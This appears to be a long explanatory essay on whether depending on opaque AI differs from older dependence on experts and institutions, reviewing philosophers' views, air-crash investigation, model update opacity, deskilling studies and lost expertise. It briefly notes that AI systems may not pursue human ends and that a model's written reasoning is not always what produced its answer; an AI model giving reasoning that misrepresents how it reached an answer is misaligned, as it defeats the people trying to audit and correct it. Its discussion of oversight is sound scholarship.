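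They give three reasons to value understanding. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. The instrumental reason is that it lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the systems it relies on. An AI that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new domain, and it may not pursue human ends, so people need a check that does not depend entirely on the AI. The third reason, which they call collective self-determination, is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

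Their practical proposals are less restrictive than this might suggest. Researchers may delegate a task to AI if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable humans must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Doctors could use an AI-discovered treatment once trials showed that it worked, as they used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it. Scientists would label the finding "verified" and call it "understood" only once people could explain it. They would first try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm, which is close to Zittrain's idea of a balance sheet. When the stakes are exceptional, a democratic decision could temporarily set aside the requirement to understand.

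Heidari also used AI in writing the paper. She reports that she took the wording of the definition, with minor changes, from suggestions by Anthropic's model Claude. The paper's own standard allows this as long as the authors can explain and defend the definition themselves.

### Replies to three objections

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that scientists have always depended on other people's understanding. They answer that when a scientist relies on a human expert, someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person. When nobody understands an AI result, the community lacks that understanding altogether. They accept that Ortmann may be right that reliability is enough for knowledge, but hold that science also aims at understanding. They differ here from Koskinen, who thinks the reliance itself lacks a satisfactory basis.

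Another objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so their understanding would count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule this out, since communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and have changed these rules before. At present, though, AI systems have no reputation to lose, and nobody can sanction them as they would a colleague. Even if this changed, an AI's understanding would not be *human* understanding unless people could acquire it. This reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on the word "human" in the definition. Someone who cares only that the community as a whole can explain its results will ask why it matters who explains them. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it, so the argument again depends on their three reasons for valuing understanding.

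The third objection is that scientists have often let understanding lapse without much harm. Most physicists could not work out for themselves the theory behind their instruments, and hardly anyone in research still does statistics by hand. Heidari and Mohseni see two differences with AI. When people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to others, such as toolmakers and teachers, but AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results. For example, mathematicians could still judge the strategy behind the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. AI can do all the steps, including the checks people would otherwise use to catch its mistakes.

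### If AI were reliable and well-meaning

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is competent, but not that it shares human aims. They say that if people could verify that it shared those aims, the instrumental reason would matter less, but the other two would matter just as much.

Part of the instrumental reason would also survive. A perfectly reliable and well-meaning system could still become unavailable because of a war, a long power failure or a company's collapse, and people who had kept no understanding would then be in trouble.

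The self-determination reason would also survive, but it supports less than it first appears to. Heidari and Mohseni write that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. This is too strong, since a patient can refuse a drug that makes her sick without knowing how it works. They use the analogy of an election, where even an AI that could predict the winner with certainty would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. That is a good argument for leaving decisions to people, but a much weaker one for requiring anyone to understand how an AI reaches its results, because voters routinely decide matters they only partly understand. Heidari and Mohseni could respond that people need to understand the consequences of their choices. But a trustworthy AI could describe those consequences accurately even if no one could follow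 how it worked them out.

Heidari and Mohseni use self-determination mainly to argue that humans should direct science, and the other two reasons to argue that humans should understand it. So if people could confirm that AI was reliable and well-meaning, the case for understanding would rest mostly on its value in itself and on the ability to manage without AI.

The intrinsic reason does not depend on AI having flaws, but it is hard to weigh against other things. Understanding why a vaccine works may be a great achievement, yet few people would delay the vaccine for it. Other unexplained results hardly matter. Zittrain gives the example of a peanut butter and banana pizza recipe generated by machine learning, which people may as well enjoy without a theory of why it tastes good. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that spending money to explain results that already work leaves less for finding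 new ones.

Koskinen's argument would be weakened more. She thinks scientists need trust because colleagues can be dishonest or careless, or make unacceptable value judgments. If testers showed that a system did none of these things, scientists would still have to trust the testers, but the chain would then end with people who can answer for their work. Koskinen could object that testers can vouch only for a system's results, not its grounds. To explain why this matters when the results are good and the values acceptable, she would need something like Heidari and Mohseni's claim that understanding has a value of its own.

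### Whether anyone understood the old systems

The discontinuity view also depends on a claim about the past. Koskinen writes that someone in the scientific community always knows everything relevant about how an ordinary instrument works. Elsewhere she is more careful, saying that scientists have until now depended in this way on responsible agents, and adding "or at least they have been taken to exist".

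She was right to add this because, as Boge noted, even instrument makers only partly understand their own products. Large systems outside science are often understood even less. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland made a routine change to its software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or check their balances. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. The trouble continued for days while the bank tried to find out what had gone wrong. Zittrain uses the case to illustrate technical debt, the complexity that builds up when people keep making quick changes to a system. Banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a 1960s language that most universities no longer teach, and they have connected these programs to newer websites, phone apps and other banks' systems.

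These examples suggest that often nobody understood the older systems, but someone could have found out how they worked. Engineers can read a bank's code, even if it takes them a long time, whereas reading the numbers inside an essentially opaque model does not tell anyone why it gave a particular answer. AI therefore still differs from older systems, but by less than the discontinuity view first suggested. The difference may also matter little in practice when an older system is too expensive to understand. Consulting firms have charged banks such as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia hundreds of millions of dollars to replace their old systems.

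Heidari and Mohseni accept that science never reaches full understanding, and they judge a practice by whether it moves the community toward that ideal or away from it. This standard protects their argument from most historical counterexamples, but it also requires them to show that AI moves science further away from understanding than earlier tools did. Their claim that understanding used to pass to other people is doubtful as a general rule, since the bank's programmers retired without leaving enough successors who knew COBOL. They are more convincing when they argue that if AI systems both produce and check results, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes, even ones they could have understood.

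### One expert or a group

Koskinen often writes as if one person must fully understand an instrument. This fits poorly with her own description of modern research, in which nobody can vouch for the whole of a joint result, as with Hardwig's 99 physicists. But her argument would still work if each part of the research had somebody who understood it and answered for it. The objection to opaque AI would then be that nobody understands and answers for the trained model.

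Heidari and Mohseni explicitly allow that a group can understand something no member grasps as a whole. But they adopt the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes an empty idea if no member has to grasp anything. They therefore require that the human members together hold the understanding, and that the community as a whole can check and contest it.

It is surprisingly hard to divide the understanding of a neural network into parts. Some people know what data went into it, others wrote the training program, and others designed the chips. Each step of the arithmetic is simple. Together, these people understand all of this, but they still may not be able to say why the network identified a picture as a cat. Zittrain says that the builders of Inception, a Google image recognition system, know how they made it but not how it gets a given image right.

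So besides having someone who knows each part, the members must be able to combine their knowledge to answer questions about the result, such as why they should accept it and what would show it to be wrong. The physicists could do this by passing a question to the colleagues who took the measurement. The tin buyers in Hayek's example could not, but it was still sensible for them to rely on the price.

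A defender of the discontinuity view can reply that science has stricter standards than a market, because scientists owe one another public reasons for their claims. This reply is plausible, but it narrows the view's scope. Koskinen's argument is about trust among scientists, and Heidari and Mohseni's is mostly about what science is for. Neither shows that the streetcar passenger loses anything when an opaque system starts driving the car, if it drives safely and the company answers for accidents. Of the reasons they give, self-determination applies most clearly to people outside science, because the passenger is also a citizen who may have to vote on how the city runs its streetcars.

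## The case that AI makes an old problem worse

According to the intensification view, AI worsens an old problem rather than creating a new kind. Its defenders agree with the continuity view that people have always depended on processes they could not follow, but they think managing this dependence has always taken a lot of resources and that AI is increasing the amount needed. For example, a mayor cannot watch every streetcar driver, so the city hires inspectors, and then somebody has to watch the inspectors. The philosopher Eric Schliesser defended this view in two essays on the group blog Crooked Timber in 2026.

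### Offices that watch other offices

Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) applies Humphreys's idea of opacity to decision-makers who cannot follow the steps of a process in time to act. The process can be a computation, a brain or a government department. This kind of opacity is usually due to limited time and money, and people could often follow more of the steps if they spent more of both.

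Schliesser finds an early account of the problem in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). The ruler of a nation can't see for himself how it is doing, as the owner of an estate can, so he has to govern through officials and tax collectors. But he can't see what they are doing either. He can appoint people to monitor them, or he can learn about the population more directly, through a census or a register of births and property deeds. Each remedy adds another office whose work he can't follow, which Schliesser thinks is partly why government has grown since the mid-18th century. Companies have the same problem, and may spend as much on checking a mass-produced product as on making and packaging it.

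Schliesser's June essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), adds large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, to the discussion. They replace steps that somebody could have inspected, and organizations that use them heavily will redesign their procedures around them. Many of these procedures exist to keep opacity under control. A court, for example, decides which of two property deeds is valid, so that everyone else can rely on the answer. Lawyers who file documents containing a language model's mistakes damage an institution that people use to catch mistakes made elsewhere. Schliesser thinks this is why judges have been so critical.

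He expects institutions to respond by checking more, and therefore to need more experts. An AI answer often comes without the steps behind it, so a skilled person has to judge whether it is right, and this gets harder as AI solves the easy problems and leaves the difficult ones. Machines could do some of the checking, but people would have to maintain the machines and check them too. This argument is weaker in mathematics, where software can verify a proof line by line, than in law or economic policy, where no such software exists.

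### Working backwards from a crash

Schliesser does not think any of this is a new kind of governance problem. But he thinks language models could seriously weaken reverse engineering, which is reconstructing a hidden process from the traces it leaves. He considers it one of the best ways people have of learning from disaster. He learned about it partly from George E. Smith, a philosopher who also investigated turbine failures throughout his career. Schliesser's main example is the air crash.

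In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial airplane accidents, about one per million miles flown, according to the sociologist John Downer's *Book Review* (2017), an LSE discussion of Carl Macrae's study of near misses. Downer attributes the long decline in risk since then to managers, operators and engineers examining their errors and learning from them.

Testing alone could not have done this. Regulators commonly require critical systems on an aircraft to average at least a billion hours between failures, and one test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that. Engineers therefore duplicate parts and calculate their combined reliability. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but the same fault may disable both. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation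 Paradox* that such calculations cannot explain why jetliners are so reliable. He credits manufacturers with keeping their designs stable and learning from the service history of large numbers of nearly identical aircraft.

A crash investigation works backwards roughly as follows:

1. Investigators establish what the aircraft did. Its flight recorders store readings from many of the devices with which the plane monitors itself.
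2. They look for what broke. Recorders often do not settle this, so investigators may spend months reassembling the recovered wreckage in a hangar.
3. They trace the broken part to a cause, such as a flaw in the metal, a missed inspection or a bad design.
4. Airlines and manufacturers correct the cause on other aircraft.

Suppose a cracked engine mount brings down an airliner. The wreckage shows that the crack had been growing for months, and the maintenance records show that nobody inspected the mount. The inspection was missing from the work order, which a language model had drafted from the manufacturer's manual. Investigators could learn all this without understanding the model, and Schliesser agrees that people can find out how a model's output contributed to a disaster.

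The difficulty is in finding out why the model left out the inspection. The manual may have been ambiguous, or the airline's instructions may have asked for a short document. The cause may also lie in the model's training, or in chance, since these models usually pick their words partly at random. The airline needs to know the cause to decide whether to rewrite the manual, change the instructions or stop using the model for this job. Investigators traced the Boeing crash that Günther and Kasirzadeh discussed to a decision to rely on one sensor, but the missing inspection might be traceable only to the billions of numbers that make up the model.

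Schliesser writes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and he wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable cost. Good record-keeping would supply part of what is missing. An airline could store every instruction and output, and the developer could keep the exact version of the model and run it again. Investigators could then repeat the failure hundreds of times with one sentence of the manual changed, which is impossible with an airplane. If the inspection reappeared whenever that sentence was clearer, they would have found a cause.

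They would still not know how the sentence had this effect, which limits what they could learn. Metallurgists who understand how a crack grew can tell airlines which other parts to inspect. But knowing that one sentence led a model to omit an inspection gives little basis for predicting which other sentences would do the same.

Under Smith's own rule for air crashes, being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to guard against it. This is practical when investigators can rule out most possible causes, but with a language model they may be able to rule out very few. The airline would then have to guard against almost all of them, perhaps by having a mechanic compare each work order with the manual, which would cancel much of the benefit of using the model.

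### When a familiar system changes

The stable designs that Downer credits for aviation's record are unusual in AI, where developers often retrain or replace a system within months. They have good reason to, because a system's performance tends to decline as the world comes to differ from the data it learned from (Hatherley 2025, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*). For example, a hospital may install new record-keeping software, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area.

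Updates can correct this, but they cause a problem that Hatherley calls update opacity: experts who inspect a system cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details and accepts the system's diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a second patient, who is alike in every relevant way, and gets a different diagnosis that is not necessarily better.

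People who regularly use an opaque system learn when to rely on it and when to overrule it. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates disrupted this knowledge, and that users and the system together performed much worse until the users adjusted. This can happen even when the update improves the system. Suppose the old version was right in 90 cases out of 100 and the new one is right in 95. The new version may have corrected all 10 of the old errors but made 5 new ones in cases where users had learned to trust it. Bansal's group measured this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, the score is 85 out of 90, or about 94 percent.

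Hatherley considers the objection that human experts also change their minds, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He grants that this can cause the same trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the rules on protective equipment left many doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague who gives new advice can usually answer questions about it, and a little new information seldom changes an expert's judgment as drastically as a small update can change a model's output. One model update can also affect millions of decisions at once.

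Weber's passenger didn't need to understand the streetcar because it behaved as it usually did. Someone who uses a frequently updated AI system without understanding it may not be able to count on that either, and understanding the previous version would not have protected them any better. If the developer has deleted a version that caused an accident, investigators can't examine it. Developers could solve this by keeping old versions. They could also disrupt users less by updating less often, though an outdated system has its own risks.

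### Ignorance without computers

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the June essay, suggested that relying on a language model is often opaque in the same way as relying on a human expert. He also thought that earlier computerization had made things more transparent, so language models were reversing a trend rather than intensifying one. Schliesser welcomed the comparison with experts, which he considers part of his own argument. But he thought computerization had generally replaced one kind of opacity with another. He said that many databases were supposed to make information easy to find, and now almost nobody knows how to preserve them.

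A reader of the newsletter version of *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* expected language models to make old databases much easier to understand, including the slow, arcane and error-prone systems behind US Social Security. This is a serious difficulty for Schliesser, because he claims that AI will increase opacity overall but gives no way of weighing the opacity it adds against the opacity it removes.

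In answering Easwaran, Schliesser named Elijah Millgram's *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) as one of two books that had influenced him. Millgram argues that specialists can no longer assess one another's work, because each field has its own vocabulary and its own idea of a good argument. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen 2018) illustrates this with the choice of shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and nuclear engineers reach the conclusion. Nobody can check the whole argument or notice every fact that would undermine it. Millgram wrote just before the great advances in machine learning, and *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* (Schliesser 2023) argued that opaque machines were now speeding up the process Millgram described. But Schliesser thought Millgram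 had underestimated what still connects the sciences, such as the game theory and statistical methods that many fields share.

Nguyen objected that outsiders can judge a whole field by its results. He cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning, but he trusts the field because planes generally don't crash. Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, replied that most projects draw on many specialties, so when a project fails, it may be unclear which specialty was at fault. Crash investigators face a smaller version of this problem, which existed before language models. Adding a language model to the reactor project would give investigators another possible source of failure to examine, and they could not question it as they would a chemist.

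Jeffrey Friedman's *Power without Knowledge* (2019) is about what governments need to know to solve social and economic problems: how widespread a problem is, what causes it, whether a proposed solution will work and what it will cost. Gunn (2020), in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, explains why Friedman doubts that governments can reliably find this out. A policy usually works by changing what people do, and people act on their own interpretations of their situation, which differ in ways that officials cannot easily predict. Experts may also become dogmatic, because the more they know, the more evidence they can find for what they already believe. Friedman therefore favored leaving more decisions to individuals, who can abandon a job or a product that does not suit them. He accepted that nobody can say whether the mistakes of expert government outweigh its benefits. His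 book supports the claim that rulers have long acted without the knowledge they need, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI makes this worse, because the reactions of millions of people to a new tax would be hard to predict even with a completely transparent model.

### Questioning an official and questioning a model

Another commenter on Schliesser's June essay, D. S. Battistoli, argued that language models are harder to investigate than bureaucracies. A ruler who does not understand why a bureaucracy did something can send an auditor to find out. Witnesses may lie or forget, but the auditor can in principle discover the facts. Battistoli knew of no auditor who could establish how a language model had produced its outputs, however long the audit took.

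Battistoli's example was an Amazon hiring program that learned from the company's past decisions that it should mark down résumés containing words associated with women. Amazon retrained it repeatedly but could not remove the bias, and abandoned it. The example doesn't fit the objection very well, because Amazon had a good idea of what in the data was causing the bias.

Battistoli is still right that an auditor can learn more from an office than from a model. Officials may invent their reasons afterwards, as Zerilli and colleagues pointed out, but an auditor can check their testimony against memos written at the time and other officials' memories. A language model can also produce reasons. Another commenter, SusanC, described reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it had let certain romantic stories through a content filter. The instructions had asked only about explicit sex,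 so the remedy was to rewrite them. Schliesser fears losing this sort of learning. It works only when the model's written reasoning is what actually led to its answer, which is not always the case.

Schliesser called Battistoli's argument close in spirit to his own, but did not rule out that people could one day audit a model's internal steps. His position depends on that possibility more than he acknowledges. If investigators can usually explain a model's failures after enough work, then AI has made an old task harder, as he says. If they can never explain them, the discontinuity view is closer to the truth, because an office that nobody could ever audit would be something new. Schliesser seems to have wavered, since on Crooked Timber he described the damage to reverse engineering as a "familiar" side effect, and in his newsletter he described it as a new kind.

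The continuity, discontinuity and intensification views lead to different answers to several questions:

- Must at least one living person understand a system before other people can reasonably depend on it?
- What does understanding add when people can already be certain that a result is correct?
- Can a long record of good results take the place of understanding?
- What makes it rational to defer to human experts, and do AI systems have it?
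- Can citizens govern a society that is too complex for them to follow?
- Can people stay in charge of institutions that AI runs in ways they do not understand?

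## What happens when the last human expert is gone

Hardwig thought that when people rely on one another's word, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chain can lose that person. For the brakes of a streetcar, it might have four links:

- *User.* The passenger knows that the car usually stops where it should, and tells the driver if something seems wrong.
- *Operator.* The driver knows how failing brakes feel and reports them to the depot.
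- *Engineer.* The depot's engineer can find and replace a faulty brake controller by following the manufacturer's manual.
- *Specialist.* Someone at the manufacturer knows why the controller works as it does, and what would happen if the depot changed its settings.

Each of these people answers the questions they can and passes on the rest. The specialist may be the last human expert on the controller, the only person left who can explain it and the one on whom everyone else's trust in it depends. Other parts of the streetcar have their own last experts. If the specialist retires without a successor, the cars still run. Because few questions ever reach the specialist, the depot's staff may not notice the loss for years, until a fault appears that the manual doesn't cover.

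In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider chains in which a person gives a task to an AI agent, which hands parts of it to other agents. They worry that each agent will do whatever its safety rules allow without checking whether the request makes sense, so that a small misunderstanding spreads down the chain. They also point out that a task needs little trust if its result is easy to verify, as a mathematical proof can be. Losing the last human expert therefore matters most for work that outsiders cannot easily check.

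AI can leave us without a human expert in three ways. Experts may lose their skill by letting AI do their work, newcomers may never learn the skill, or AI may make something that no person ever understood.

### Experts who stop practicing

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226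 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by 31 percent.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less attentive without it. But the study did not compare them with similar doctors who had never used AI, and other conditions changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the four centers used the freed capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can strongly affect what they find.

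Another of the study's results suggests that the later patients may have been different. With the AI, doctors at these centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to outweigh the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on, but had no clear gain or loss afterwards.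 The study cannot rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp.

The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single center. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the AI, and the weaker ones did not get worse. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also suggests that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all of the Polish doctors were experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

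So it is uncertain whether these doctors lost any skill. They also kept doing many colonoscopies without AI, which makes their case a mild test of whether relying on AI reduces skill. Handing over a task completely for years would be a harder test.

In a case that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2018, a firm withdrew software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its accountants then discovered that they no longer knew how to do parts of the job and had to relearn them. Frimpong (2026) cites the case in *AI Debris* to argue that organizations wrongly expect human skills to return by themselves once they switch a system off. One case doesn't establish how common this is, and researchers rarely get to study what happens after a company withdraws an AI system. Frimpong found no verified account, for example, of how Amazon's recruiters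 worked after the company abandoned its biased hiring program.

The accountants' firm had lost its own experts, but other firms still had people who could do the work, and textbooks explained it. A company that lost the last expert on a brake controller would not have that advantage.

### Newcomers who never learn

A profession can survive its members' lapses if it keeps training new members. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects this training. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. The other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

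The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. It was not significantly faster either, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from their own mistakes, since they typically ran into three errors, while those in the AI group typically ran into one.

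Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, while the four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors averaged 24 percent. But participants chose their own approach, and the seven may have been keener learners. The study took about an hour, and participants received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn Trio. The effect over years of real work might be larger or smaller.

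*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning about 1,000 high school students to different tools. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later unaided exam. A version of the chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this loss, so the harm apparently came from getting the answers rather than from using AI as such.

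The best learners may be less affected. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practicing competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more of a pattern associated with AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests, where AI is banned. The study is observational, so the results may reflect differences between users rather than effects of AI. But a field that needs only a few deep experts could perhaps still find them, even if most beginners learned less.

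Newcomers also need jobs where they can learn. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and the organization RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that companies had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

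The 1.5 million figure is weak evidence about AI because it is the gap between actual and projected employment, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. They also found a much smaller effect specific to beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That contrast makes AI a more plausible cause, although interest rates may also have hit those industries harder.

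*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a larger effect on new graduates. Among those with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Some people who would have become experts in one field may therefore be starting careers in another. It will take years to find out, because becoming an expert takes years.

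### Why the loss is slow to show

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A company that cuts its junior jobs keeps all of the savings, but every company that hires from the profession shares the eventual shortage. Each can plan to hire experts that somebody else has trained. Meanwhile the existing experts go on checking the AI's work competently, so everything looks stable. Lovett says that a profession-wide shortage is a prediction nobody has observed yet. He expects it to be less severe in nursing or the building trades, where beginners learn through physical work that AI does not do.

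An illustration with invented numbers shows how slow the loss could be. A field has 40 experts and loses 4 percent of them a year. It keeps its size as long as 1.6 new experts join each year, because 4 percent of 40 is 1.6. Then AI takes over the junior work, and the intake falls to 0.4 a year. If N is the number of experts and t is the number of years since the change, then

dN/dt = 0.4 − 0.04N

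N(t) = 10 + 30e^(−0.04t)

The number of experts falls from 40 toward 10, the level at which the 4 percent who leave each year match the intake of 0.4 a year. The gap of 30 shrinks by 4 percent a year, so although intake drops by three quarters at once, the number of experts falls by only about 3 percent in the first year.

The formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to leave, however long they have worked. If everyone instead retired after exactly 25 years, and the original experts were evenly spread over their careers, the field would lose 1.2 experts a year until it reached 10. The two versions look much alike for the first decade:

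| Years after the change | Experts if 4 percent leave each year | Experts if all retire after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 35 | 34 |
| 10 | 30 | 28 |
| 25 | 21 | 10 |
| 50 | 14 | 10 |

The field doesn't lose its last expert in either version, but it could lose the last expert on some part of its work. Suppose only two of the original 40 experts understood a certain procedure, and neither taught it to anyone. If 4 percent of experts leave each year, independently of one another, each of the two has a 63 percent chance of being gone after 25 years. The chance that both are gone is about 40 percent, even though the field still has 21 experts and seems reasonably healthy.

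This example assumes a much larger drop in intake than any in the Burning Glass figures. If intake fell by 8 percent, the field would eventually settle at about 37 experts. An 8 percent drop in the share of postings is not the same as an 8 percent drop in new experts, but the comparison suggests that companies would have to cut junior hiring much further before a typical profession was in danger.

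### Things that no one ever understood

If an AI writes a program and no person studies it, the program also lacks a human expert, and has lacked one from the start. Programmers call this comprehension debt, meaning that a team depends on code now and puts off understanding it. It is close to Zittrain's intellectual debt, except that the unexplained thing is ordinary code, which people can read.

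Four of the programmers in the Trio experiment came close to this by having the assistant write everything and pasting in the result. Shen and Tamkin report that these four finished in 19.5 minutes on average, faster than any other group, and ran into few or no errors. But they averaged only 39 percent on a quiz about the library their programs used. Two other participants also had the AI write their code, but then asked it to explain the code. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86 percent on the quiz. The groups are far too small to establish the size of the difference. Still, a manager who saw only the finished programs would probably not have been able to tell which programmers understood them.

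Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this problem masking. Managers see output that works and conclude that the organization can still produce, repair and adapt it. Rohde has no new data, but draws on a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and complained that it missed requirements such as compatibility with older versions.

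These programmers did understand their projects, since they could see what the AI had missed. AI has become much better at programming since then, and this could make comprehension debt grow faster, because people can leave good code alone for years but have to read bad code, as the programmers without AI did when they were learning Trio. Rohde notes that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code people understood, because engineers may have reviewed all of it carefully. To measure comprehension debt, researchers would have to ask teams to explain and repair code that they had been running for months, which neither the Trio experiment nor the METR trial did.

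The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that programmers know things about a program that its text and documentation cannot fully express, such as how it relates to the work it supports and how best to change it. In his view, a program dies when the team with this knowledge breaks up, even if it still runs, and a new team cannot fully revive it from the documents. By that standard, a program that an AI wrote and nobody studied was never alive, because no person ever had this knowledge of it.

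Naur may have been too pessimistic about reading code. A new team can run a program, change a line and see what happens, and it can now ask an AI system for an explanation and test whether it is right. AI-written code is therefore more like the banks' old COBOL programs than like an essentially opaque model. No human expert understands it now, but someone could learn to with enough work.

### Rebuilding what people have lost

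Defenders of the continuity view can answer that skills have always lapsed. Few sailors can still confidently find their position by the stars, and hardly anyone misses the tricks people needed to do division before Arabic numerals. People can often rebuild a lost skill from records if they need it again. AI might make this easier by preserving what experts knew and teaching it to others.

The United States lost and then recovered one such skill for reasons unrelated to AI. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The government later decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the agency responsible had kept few records of how to make the material, and that almost all the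 staff who knew how had retired or left. The agency built a new plant and had great trouble getting it to work. The auditors put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published an account of the cause in the same year. The new plant cleaned one of the ingredients with a modern process, which removed an impurity that the old process had left in. The finished material needed that impurity. The original process's designers had not known this, so they could not have written it down, and asking them might not have helped.

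Fogbank's last experts did not fully understand it either. They had a procedure that worked and ingredients that happened to suit it. To recover it, the government needed money, several years, chemists with good general training, and some knowledge of the old process to compare with the new one. It also needed a way to tell good Fogbank from bad, because otherwise nobody would have known that anything was wrong. People eventually understood the material better than its first makers had. This supports the continuity view, but less strongly than it might seem, because most lost skills will not get the funding that a nuclear weapons program does.

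AI has one advantage over a retired chemist, since a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again. This preserves the ability to get results, but not anyone's understanding of how to get them.

Whether AI can pass on understanding is a separate question, and some of the evidence is encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on a trial of tools that teachers had built for their own courses. Many of these tools coached students through a problem without giving away the answer, like the chatbot that gave hints to the high school students.

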